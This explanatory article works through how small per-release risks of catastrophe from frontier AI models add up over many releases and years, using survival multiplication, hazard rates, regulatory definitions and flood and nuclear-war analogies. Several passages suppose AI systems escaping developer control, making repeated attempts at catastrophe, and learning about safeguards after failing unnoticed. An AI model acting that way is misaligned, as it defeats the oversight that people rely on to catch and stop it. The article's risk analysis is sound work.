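# How Small Catastrophic Risks from AI Models Add Up over Many Releases and Years

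## What does it mean for AI risk to add up from one release to the next?

The cumulative risk from AI models is the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe over a stated period. It can be large even when the risk from each model is small. Suppose that each new frontier model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and that companies release 30 such models a year for ten years. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade is then about 26%. Someone deciding about any one of those 300 models would be considering a 0.1% risk, while people who live through all the releases would face the full 26%.

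The 0.1% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Before anyone can estimate it better, they have to define "model", "release" and "catastrophe", and decide what a probability means for something that happens only once.

### Frontier models and releases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it appears. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, similarly counts models and whole systems (a model plus the software around it) that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

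Legislators have preferred to define frontier models by a fixed amount of training computation. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same figure in the version set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

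These definitions cover increasingly different sets of models over time. A relative test compares models with the rest of the field, so last year's leading model eventually stops qualifying. A fixed computing threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper, but it misses a capable model that needed less computing. California's Department of Technology has to reconsider the state's definition by January 2027 and every year after that. The choice of definition changes how many models' risks are added together.

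A release occurs when a company makes one new frontier model available to people outside the company. SB 53 defines "deploy" similarly, but excludes giving a model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it. It is less clear whether an update counts as a release. Developers in both states must publish a report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an old one, but large developers are largely left to explain which changes they treat as substantial.

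Internal use is a bigger gap in a count of releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. A model could cause harm inside the company before it is released, or even if it never is. California's large developers must send summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use to the state, by default every three months, separately from their reports on new models. A full total would also need a separate entry for this risk.

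### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe is the harmful event whose probability someone is estimating, and people choose very different events. The two state laws set a fairly low bar. They require a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

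Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term for something much worse. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing such risks, the company ties the term to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. Another footnote, on new biological and chemical weapons, sets the threshold at events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

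*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classifies the ways people could lose control of AI systems by how severe and lasting they are, rather than starting from deaths or dollars. The least serious are "deviations", which do some harm but fall short of the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. Next come losses of control that do great damage and are difficult but not impossible to contain. The most serious is a loss of control that is maximally severe and permanent. It could begin without any deaths, so it is hard to place on the same scale as the California figure.

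Probabilities of such different events cannot simply be added together. Suppose one assessor estimates a 1% chance that a model causes an incident with more than 50 deaths, and another estimates a 0.1% chance that a second model causes human extinction. The total, 1.1%, is neither the chance of extinction nor the chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths. The first figure includes incidents far smaller than extinction, and the second leaves out disasters that kill more than 50 people but not everyone. To combine the two figures, someone would first have to restate them for the same event, which requires estimating how often a smaller disaster grows into the larger one.

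The same problem arises when harm is measured in money. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That is hundreds of times the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. The paper warns against comparing the two directly, because the annual figure sums many incidents and includes spending on defence, whereas the threshold concerns property damage from one incident.

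Many developers estimate marginal risk, meaning the increase in risk over some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that this baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last one, every step can look negligible while the absolute level of risk keeps climbing, which they describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic. Readers could add up the increases to find the total if each were measured from the previous step in one continuous series, but not if the baselines are mixed.

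### Probability for something that happens once

The per-release risk, p, is the probability that one release causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened before it. We can estimate a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a company releases a particular model only once. Whether or not a catastrophe follows, we can't tell from that one outcome whether p was 0.1% or 1%.

For a one-off event, a probability is best read as a degree of confidence that the evidence supports. Such probabilities can be checked against the facts only in large numbers. Of all the events to which a good forecaster assigns 0.1%, about one in a thousand should happen. Checking forecasts of AI catastrophe this way would take thousands of releases. Until then, the estimates need another basis. Risk estimates usually come from sources such as historical data, modelling and expert judgment (Koessler,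 Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). There is little data from past incidents with frontier AI, so estimates rely mostly on modelling and judgment, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider less reliable. Two careful people could assess the same AI model and differ by a factor of ten without either having made an obvious mistake.

Assuming that releases are independent means assuming that knowing whether one causes a catastrophe doesn't help predict whether another will. Unlike two coins, two AI models may well not be independent. If they come from the same company and share training methods and safeguards, an unnoticed flaw in one could easily be in the other too, and an uneventful year for the first is some evidence about the second.

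The words "given that none has happened before it" deal with part of this problem. Anterola and colleagues define chances the same way in their model of a cyberattack, where the chance of success at each phase assumes that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. By a basic rule of probability, multiplying these chances gives the exact overall chance, whether or not the phases are linked. But whoever estimates each chance still has to account for any links. For example, an estimate of the 200th release's risk has to take into account what can be learned from 199 releases without a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglected links of this kind between the phases of an attack. The example of the 300 releases also leaves them out, since it uses the same 0.1% for every release.

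### A limit on each release and a ceiling on the total

A ceiling (C) is the highest cumulative risk that a rule or proposal allows over a stated period. A per-release limit is the highest risk that any one release may carry if the total is to stay under that ceiling. A rule about single releases, even one that sounds strict, puts no useful bound on the total unless it accounts for how many releases there will be. All 300 releases in the example comply with the rule "No release may carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe", yet the risk over the decade is 26%.

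Regulators in other fields have faced a similar problem. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period, because it then governs a smaller share of the overall risk. In their example, American rocket launch operators used to face a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), and later faced a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk hardly changed, since the three older limits added up to 90 in a million. Anyone who took the old limit of 30 as the total would have underestimated the permitted risk by a factor of three. The overall risk from AI is divided among far more than three releases, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

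A company can limit the risk from its own releases, but it cannot limit the total risk from all companies' releases because it does not control what its competitors release. It therefore matters who sets the limits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports that the 166 experts surveyed in 2024 generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice for setting limits on risk.

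### Decisions about one model at a time

Most safety decisions concern a single model. The leading developers have each published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will manage severe risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes these frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards once a model has them. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, applies to a model that can automate entire cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model that tests below such a threshold needs no extra safeguards under that threshold, however many earlier models also tested below it, even though the public is exposed to all of these models together.

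In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies and regulators also define risk thresholds, which state directly how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be. One might specify that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. At the time, companies did not appear to have any clear limits of this kind. Risk thresholds are appealing because capability is only a proxy for danger. The harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well prepared society is, so thresholds set without any estimate of risk may tolerate far more danger in one field than in another.

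Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce low ones, and agreeing on an acceptable level of risk means weighing lives against benefits. Because of these objections, Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk estimates indirectly. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then model how an AI's abilities could lead to actual harm, to find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. From then on, the company would mostly rely on that level, called the capability threshold. They thought that even in this role, risk estimates should inform decisions and not settle them.

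This is a sensible compromise for judging one model, but it makes the total risk across releases harder to estimate. Probabilities for the same event can be combined across releases, but a capability threshold alone, unlike a risk threshold, doesn't include a probability.

Companies have adopted little of the proposal. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by the evaluation group METR, which found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published company policies. In July 2026 they compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies and found that only Google DeepMind's referred to expected harm, "at severe scale" and without giving a figure. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category that February. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were still the usual criterion and that developers tend to accept or reject risks one by one. They also found that rules for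 judging even a single model's combined risks are often missing or left implicit, and they list tracking risk as it accumulates across all developers as an open problem.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, governments set out to identify the point at which risks from frontier AI become severe, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that no authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds has appeared. Part of the reason is technical. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no agreement on the best available methods for modelling these risks.

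In the change log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, that quantify risk across all the models it has deployed rather than one model at a time. Anthropic also recognises in the accompanying policy that overall catastrophic risk depends on many developers. Its response, which not everyone would agree with, was to separate what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, whereas earlier versions of the policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did.

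## How do many small probabilities combine into one?

A series of releases avoids catastrophe only if every release in it does. The calculation therefore starts with each release's survival probability, the chance that it causes no catastrophe, and converts these probabilities into a risk for the whole series at the end.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

For example, the first of two releases might have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the second a 2% chance if the first did not cause one. In 10,000 possible futures that match these odds, the first release causes a catastrophe in 100, leaving 9,900. The second causes one in 2% of those, or 198, leaving 9,702. The chance of getting through both releases without a catastrophe is therefore 0.99 × 0.98, or 97.02%, and the cumulative risk is the other 2.98%.

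A third release would take its own share of the remaining 9,702 futures, and so on. If the per-release risks are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the cumulative risk P is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

When every release carries the same risk p, this shortens to P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the earlier example of 300 releases at 0.1% each, the chance that none causes a catastrophe is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.741, so the cumulative risk is about 25.9%.

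Engineers use the same rule for machines that stop working if any one part fails. A missile with 100 essential parts, each 99% reliable, would work only about 37% of the time. According to the US Naval Sea Systems Command, the team behind the V-1 missile used the rule during the Second World War in what was probably the first reliability model. Some engineers call the rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a pioneer of reliability engineering.

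Multiplying probabilities can also make a danger smaller. In the cyberattack model that Anterola and colleagues built, an attacker has to complete every phase, so each extra phase makes a successful attack less likely. The chance of a catastrophe from AI releases instead grows with each release, because only one of them has to go wrong.

The table gives the cumulative risk for four levels of per-release risk, assuming that every release carries the same risk.

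| Risk per release | 30 releases | 100 releases | 300 releases | 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.0% | 63.4% | 95.1% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 2.96% | 9.52% | 25.9% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.30% | 1.00% | 2.96% | 9.52% |
| 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 1.00% |

Thirty releases with a 1% risk each and 300 releases with a 0.1% risk each give almost the same total risk. If developers made each model ten times safer but released ten times as many, the total risk to the public would barely change.

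At a higher risk of 2% per release, the formula gives a cumulative risk of 50.7% after 35 releases, which makes a catastrophe more likely than not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) warned against applying this limit to one model at a time. If OpenAI's chief executive accepted a 2% risk for GPT-5, the same reasoning would presumably allow another 2% for GPT-6, and for each new model from every competitor. Häggström concluded that after "a few dozen releases" humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

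### Where independence comes in

As with the phases of a cyberattack, the product is exact even if the releases are linked, because each risk is estimated assuming no earlier catastrophe. Medical researchers calculate survival in the same way. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, a guide to survival statistics, gives the example of a patient in intensive care. The chance of surviving three days is the product of the chances of surviving each day, given survival through the days before. This holds even though the patient's condition on the second day depends on the first.

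Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, a proposal for how developers could argue that their AI systems are safe to use, give the rule for two events in this conditional form:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)][1 − P(B)].

The vertical bar means "given", so P(A | not B) is the chance of A if B does not happen.

Assessing each release in isolation and then multiplying the results assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose two models share a hidden flaw. There is a 1% chance that the flaw is bad enough to make either model cause a catastrophe, and nothing else can go wrong. Assessed separately, each model has a 1% risk, and the formula gives a total of 1.99%. But if the first release causes no catastrophe, the flaw must be harmless, so the second release adds no risk and the true total is 1%. The formula gives the right total when p₂ is 0%, because p₂ is the risk that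 remains once the first release has turned out to be safe.

The short version, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also requires this remaining risk to be the same at every release. Clymer and colleagues discuss a similar calculation for many AI systems operating during one deployment. They call the short version a "naive model", partly because developers may notice failed attempts to cause a catastrophe and respond to them. In an extreme example, a developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one clear and competent attempt, so a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds first.

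Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 9% chance of being caught by the developer, and a 90% chance of failing unnoticed. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, however long the attempts go on. The short formula would give 63% after 100 attempts. The full product still gives the right answer, with later risks getting smaller because the developer is increasingly likely to have already withdrawn everything. Clymer and colleagues caution that the attempts would not really be independent, because an AI system that fails unnoticed might learn about the safeguards and have a better chance next time.

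### Adding the risks instead

The quickest way to estimate the total is to add the risks. For 300 releases at 0.1%, this gives 30%, which is above the true 25.9%. In the example of two releases, adding 1% and 2% gives 3%, or 300 futures out of 10,000, but a catastrophe happens in only 298. The sum applies the second release's 2% to all 10,000 futures, including the 100 in which the first release has already caused a catastrophe, so it counts 2 futures twice.

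NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a guide to working out how part failures lead to system failures, calls this shortcut the "rare event approximation". It notes that adding the probabilities of two events never understates the chance that at least one of them happens. This holds for any number of events, whether or not they are independent.

That makes addition useful for anyone who wants to be cautious. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for tracking AI risk over time, starts with a total allowed probability of failure and divides it equally among three components of risk and all the future steps being considered. If the allowed total were 3% over ten steps, each of the 30 shares would be 0.1%, less a margin for errors in the estimates. The total could not exceed 3%, even if the failures were linked in unidentified ways. The paper describes the equal split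 as easy to use but not necessarily efficient, since a better-informed planner could give some components or steps a larger share.

If the risks are independent and add up to S, then S overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe by no more than S²/2. Each pair of releases adds at most the product of its two risks to the overstatement, and these products total no more than S²/2. The same limit holds for linked releases if each risk is the chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened earlier.

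When the risks add up to 10%, the error is at most half a percentage point, which hardly matters given how uncertain the estimates are. At 30%, the error could be up to 4.5 points, and in the example of 300 releases it is 4.1. NASA advises analysts to switch to a more accurate method once the sum exceeds 10%.

Adding the probabilities doesn't work for 300 releases at 1% each. The sum is 300%, which cannot be a probability, while the true probability of at least one catastrophe is 95.1%. If the catastrophe can happen repeatedly, such as an incident that costs a billion dollars, the 300% means that an average of three catastrophes should be expected, provided that companies keep releasing models at the same risk after each one. Some series of 300 releases would include five such incidents and others none, so an average of three is compatible with a 4.9% chance of having none.

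### An exact sum, using logarithms

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they give an exact version of the sum. Each risk p becomes −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. If these values add up to H, the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

For a small risk, the converted value is almost the same as the risk itself. A risk of 0.1% becomes 0.0010005, and 300 of these add up to 0.30015, which converts back to 25.9%. The difference grows with the risk, so 5% becomes 0.0513 and 50% becomes 0.693. A 100% risk would become infinite, so any finite number of risks below 100% leaves some chance of survival.

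*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, applies this conversion to a very large risk. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project put the chance of catastrophe, which the paper defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, at 75% over a period of full-speed AI takeoff. A 75% risk converts to about 1.386, twice the value for 50%, so facing it is equivalent to facing two 50% risks in a row. The paper calls the total H the cumulative hazard, which can build up in separate steps or continuously, at a hazard rate.

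### One dangerous release among hundreds

Real releases are unlikely to carry equal risks. Suppose that 299 releases have a 0.01% risk each and one has a 5% risk, perhaps because its developer missed a dangerous ability during testing. The chance that none of the 299 safer releases causes a catastrophe is about 97.05%. Multiplying this by the 95% chance that the riskier release doesn't cause one gives 92.2%, so the cumulative risk is 7.8%. The order of the releases doesn't affect this total.

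The 299 safer releases would carry a combined risk of only 2.9%, so the single dangerous one contributes more than all the others together. Halving the dangerous release's risk would lower the total to 5.4%, while halving the risk of every other release would lower it only to 6.4% and would presumably take far more work.

Examining a typical release would therefore be misleading. Almost all of the 300 models have a risk of 0.01%, and assuming that all of them do gives a total of 3.0%, well under half the true figure. An auditor who examined 30 models chosen at random would have a 90% chance of missing the dangerous one. The average risk is a much better guide, but calculating it requires knowing about the exception. The average here is about 0.027%, and 300 releases at that level give a total of 7.7%, very close to the true figure.

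### Two common mistakes

If each release carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 releases is about 63%. The result is nearly the same for any 1-in-n risk repeated n times when n is large, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe every time approaches 1/e, or about 37%. Assuming that a catastrophe is certain within 1,000 releases mistakes an average for a guarantee. A repeatable event with a 1-in-1,000 chance happens once per 1,000 trials on average, but it never happens in about 37% of such series, and the 26% or so in which it happens twice or more keep the average at one. At this risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 95% after about 3,000 releases.

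In the 1756 edition of *The Doctrine of Chances*, Abraham de Moivre worked out how many trials it takes for an event to become as likely as not. He multiplied the chances of failure together, as in the formula above, and used logarithms to find when the product falls to one half. If the odds against the event are q to 1, and q is fairly large, the answer is about 0.7q. The odds against throwing two aces with a pair of dice are 35 to 1, so an even chance takes between 24 and 25 throws. For releases with a 0.1% risk, the odds are 999 to 1 and the rule gives about 700 releases. In Häggström's case, the odds are 49 to 1 and the rule gives just over 34, consistent with the 35 releases needed to pass one half.

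The other mistake is to think that a release is "due" to fail after many safe ones. Suppose each release is known to carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, regardless of what happened before, and 200 of 300 planned releases have passed without one. The risk of the next release is still 0.1%. The chance of a catastrophe in the remaining 100 is 9.5%, compared with 25.9% for all 300 at the start. It has fallen only because fewer releases remain.

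When the risk per release is unknown, a safe record is some reason to lower our estimate. Two hundred safe releases in a row are about six times as likely if the risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%. The next release could still be more dangerous than the earlier ones if the model is more capable or its safeguards are weaker.

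## How are monthly, yearly and lifetime risks converted into one another?

In the example of 300 releases, companies release 30 models a year for ten years, so the 25.9% risk over the decade equals a 2.96% risk each year. Published estimates of catastrophic risk may cover a year, a century or a human lifetime, so we have to convert them to the same length of time before comparing them.

### Hazard rates

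The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at a given moment, if none has happened yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. If the rate is constant, H is the rate times the length of the period.

For example, a hazard rate of 0.12 a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 over one year. To turn this into a probability, we could treat the year as twelve months with a 1% risk each. The chance of getting through all twelve is 0.99¹², or 88.64%. Using 365 days with a risk of about 0.033% each is more precise and gives 88.69%. Even shorter intervals hardly change the result, which approaches e^(−0.12). The risk for the year is therefore 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11.3%. So the conversion 1 − e^(−H) works for a continuous risk as well as for separate releases.

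A hazard rate can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. A rate of 2 a year gives an 86.5% chance of catastrophe within one year and a 98.2% chance within two. The cumulative hazards for the two years add up to 4, but adding the probabilities for each year does not give the two-year probability.

### Converting a constant risk

The formula for equally risky releases also works for years. If the risk in each year is a, given that no catastrophe has happened before, the cumulative risk over T years is

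P = 1 − (1 − a)^T.

To go the other way, take the T-th root of the survival probability:

a = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

A 10% risk over a decade leaves a 90% chance of survival. The tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895, so the equivalent annual risk is about 1.05%. The same formulas convert between months and years, with T set to 12. A monthly risk of 1% is 11.4% a year, and an annual risk of 1% is 0.084% a month.

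| Risk per year | Per month | Per decade | Over 80 years | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0008% | 0.10% | 0.80% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% | 0.008% | 1.00% | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 0.084% | 9.6% | 55.2% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 0.87% | 65.1% | 99.98% | 99.997% |

The best-known use of these formulas is for floods. In the 1960s the US government based its flood insurance programme on the flood that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year. It is called the "100-year flood" because such floods come once in 100 years on average. According to the US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a home in the area that such a flood would cover has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The formula gives the same result, since 1 − 0.99³⁰ is 26.0%. Over an 80-year life the chance would be 55%.

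Floods don't come at regular intervals, though the name "10-year flood" suggests they do. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between 10-year floods have ranged from 4 to 28 years. USGS now encourages people to state the annual probability instead.

### When multiplication is good enough

Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years is a form of the addition shortcut, so it also works only when the total is small. The "500-year flood" has a 0.2% chance of happening each year. Multiplying by 30 gives 6%, and the exact answer is 5.8%. *The myth of the 100-year flood* (Wittenberg, 2017) reports the 6% figure for a 30-year mortgage. For the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance each year, multiplication gives 30% over 30 years instead of 26%. Over 80 years it gives 80% instead of 55%, and over 120 years it gives an impossible 120%.

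Dividing a long-term risk by the number of years makes the opposite error and understates the annual risk. The error is large when the long-term risk is high. Dividing a 90% risk over a decade by ten gives 9% a year, less than half the correct figure of 20.6%. Ten years at 9% would produce a total risk of only 61%.

Bridge engineers work with risks so small that dividing a lifetime risk by the number of years gives almost exactly the yearly risk. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO, 2010) gives a target of 2 in 10,000 for the chance that a bridge designed to last 75 years will exceed its strength limit in that time, which it equates to 2.7 in a million per year. Division gives 2.67 in a million, and the exact formula gives a figure only about 0.01% higher, so AASHTO's conversion is correct.

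Rounding makes a larger difference. AASHTO also states its target as a "reliability index" of 3.5. According to Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), the index compares the average margin between a structure's strength and its load with how much that margin varies. If the margin follows a normal distribution, an index of 3.5 corresponds to a failure risk of about 2.3 in 10,000, which converts to 3.1 in a million per year. The index also changes with the period. The annual target has an index of 4.6, so someone who compared the two indices without their periods would think the annual target was much stricter, although both describe the same bridge.

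AASHTO warns readers to be careful with such comparisons, partly because rules for extreme events often use annual probabilities. For example, according to the software company QuakeManager, AASHTO's earthquake rules require bridges to protect lives in shaking that has a 7% chance of being exceeded in 75 years, while the maps that designers use are for a 5% chance in 50 years. Converting each to a hazard rate, and then to an average time between such events, gives 1,033 years for the rule and 975 for the maps, a difference of about 6%. The 7% is the chance of stronger shaking, not the chance of a collapse.

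### Two estimates of risks to civilisation

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at around one in six. Ord meant human extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which people could never recover. A one-in-six risk spread evenly over 100 years is 0.18% a year. Ord estimated the risk for the whole twentieth century at one in a hundred, or about 0.01% a year.

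The annual figure depends on whether "the century" means the next 100 years or the 80 years that were left of the 21st century when *The Precipice* appeared. A one-in-six risk over 80 years would be 0.23% a year. The 100-year period is probably right, because the book breaks the estimate down in a table that covers the next 100 years, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, which Ord intended to show only the right order of magnitude.

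In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), Martin Hellman of Stanford University put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from roughly 0.3% to 3%. Over a century, 1% a year becomes 63%, and the range becomes 26% to 95%. In a later chapter, Hellman uses the same rate to argue that a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war during an 85-year life, since 1% a year becomes 57% over that time.

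Hellman reached the estimate by converting other rates and asking whether the results were believable. At 10% a year, the chance of getting through 60 years of mutual nuclear deterrence without such a war would have been less than 1 in 500, so 10% is almost surely too high. At 0.1% a year, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years on average before a war, which Hellman considers too optimistic. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman applies the same test to more extreme proposals, such as a risk of 1% a day, which would give a 97% chance of war within a year.

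The argument against a 10% annual risk of nuclear war is stronger than the argument against 0.1%. Sixty years without a nuclear war would be very surprising at 10% a year, but would be the most likely outcome at 0.1%. Hellman rejects the lower figure based on judgment about how often crises could have gone wrong, and on informal polls in which most of about 1,000 people agreed. The record also does little to distinguish between rates within Hellman's own range. The chance of 60 years without a war is 84% at 0.3% a year and 16% at 3%.

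Hellman had earlier estimated a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year from just one way deterrence could fail, which compounds to between 2% and 39% over a century. An estimate for one cause should be lower than an estimate for all causes, so the two estimates are compatible.

Converting two estimates to the same period makes them comparable only if they are about the same event. Hellman's 1% a year is more than five times Ord's 0.18%, but the two are compatible because Hellman's is the chance of nuclear war and Ord's is the chance of humanity's end. Ord warns that treating the first as the second would be a large exaggeration, since it is far from certain that a nuclear war would kill everyone or permanently end civilisation.

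### Estimates without a period

Some widely quoted estimates of AI risk can't be converted because they don't specify a time period. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The general version of the question gave no period, and the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 language models asked the same question.

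That 10% is equivalent to 1.05% a year if it refers to the next ten years, about 0.11% a year if it refers to the next century, and about 0.011% a year if it refers to the next thousand years. The question is compatible with any of these periods, so two respondents who give the same number may have different periods in mind. Dividing the median by a chosen number of years would assume a period that the respondents didn't give.

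The models' close agreement doesn't solve this problem. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk cautions that the models probably echo their training data, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Models that have learned the same published figure would agree on it whether or not its source stated a time period.

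The question has no end date, so taken literally it covers the whole future. An answer of 10% then means that the cumulative hazard over all that time is only about 0.105. Any constant rate above zero would eventually add up to more than that, so anyone who means the answer literally is implying that the risk will eventually fall towards zero.

### Rates that change

Real hazard rates vary over time, so an annual average can be accurate over decades and still be badly wrong for nearly every week. Ord estimated that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, whose main events took place within a week, had a 10% to 50% chance of escalating to nuclear war. That is a cumulative hazard of 0.105 to 0.693, which would take between 10 and 69 years to build up at Hellman's average rate of 1% a year.

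Hellman uses a constant rate for the future anyway, because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come. This is reasonable for a total over many years if the average rate is about right, because the probability over the whole period depends only on the cumulative hazard. It works less well if the rate has a trend, such as when safeguards keep improving or models keep getting more dangerous. The choice between years and releases as the unit also matters, because some risks grow with time in use and others come with each new model.

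A constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run. At 0.1% per release, for example, the chance of survival halves about every 693 releases. Reducing the risk to a lower constant level delays catastrophe but doesn't prevent it. At 0.001% per release, the chance of survival halves about every 69,000 releases.

Permanent survival is possible if the risks shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Each per-release risk p adds −ln(1 − p) to the cumulative hazard. This amount is at least p and, for risks of up to 50%, at most 1.4 times p. The total hazard is therefore finite if the risks have a finite sum and none of them is 100%, which leaves some chance of surviving forever. If the sum of the risks grows without limit, so does the hazard, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

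Suppose that the first release has a 0.5% risk and that each later one has 5% less risk than the one before. The second release then has a risk of 0.475% and the third about 0.451%. The sum of all the risks is the first risk divided by the rate of decline, or 0.005 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1. The cumulative risk never rises above about 9.5%, however many releases follow. If each release had only 1% less risk than the one before, the sum would be 0.5 and the cumulative risk could reach about 39%.

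Now suppose that the first release again has a 0.5% risk, but that the risk falls as 1/k, where k is the release's place in the series. The second release then has half the risk of the first, and the third has a third of it. From the second release through the 88th, each release is safer than its counterpart in the other series. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain if the releases never stop.

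The 1/k series eventually makes catastrophe certain, but this can take a very long time. After 300 releases, its cumulative risk is only 3.1%, compared with 9.5% for the series that falls by 5% each time. The 1/k series would need about 280 million releases to catch up, and about 10⁶⁰ to reach an even chance of catastrophe. For people choosing between these two paths over the next few decades, the 1/k path is much safer. The finite-sum condition matters for claims about humanity's whole future, but it is a poor guide to a decision about the next 300 models.

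### The time of perils

Some writers on existential risk make claims about the whole future. Ord calls the present level of risk "unsustainable". At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for only about 380 years. In *The Precipice*, Ord concludes that people will either reduce the risk to a sustainable level or destroy themselves, so the dangerous period is unlikely to last more than a few centuries.

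The arithmetic supports narrowing the possibilities to these two outcomes, but it doesn't show which is more likely. Ord thinks humanity will probably survive, because people cause these risks and can therefore deal with them. The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier called such a period the "time of perils", in which civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves, and some learn to limit that power in time while others perish. On this view, people lack the wisdom to manage their technology, and the risk will fall once they acquire it.

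The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the view that a large drop in existential risk is coming, first in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), and then in *High risk, low reward*. He mainly disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value because it protects an immense future. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive only another four centuries on average, so there is no immense future to protect.

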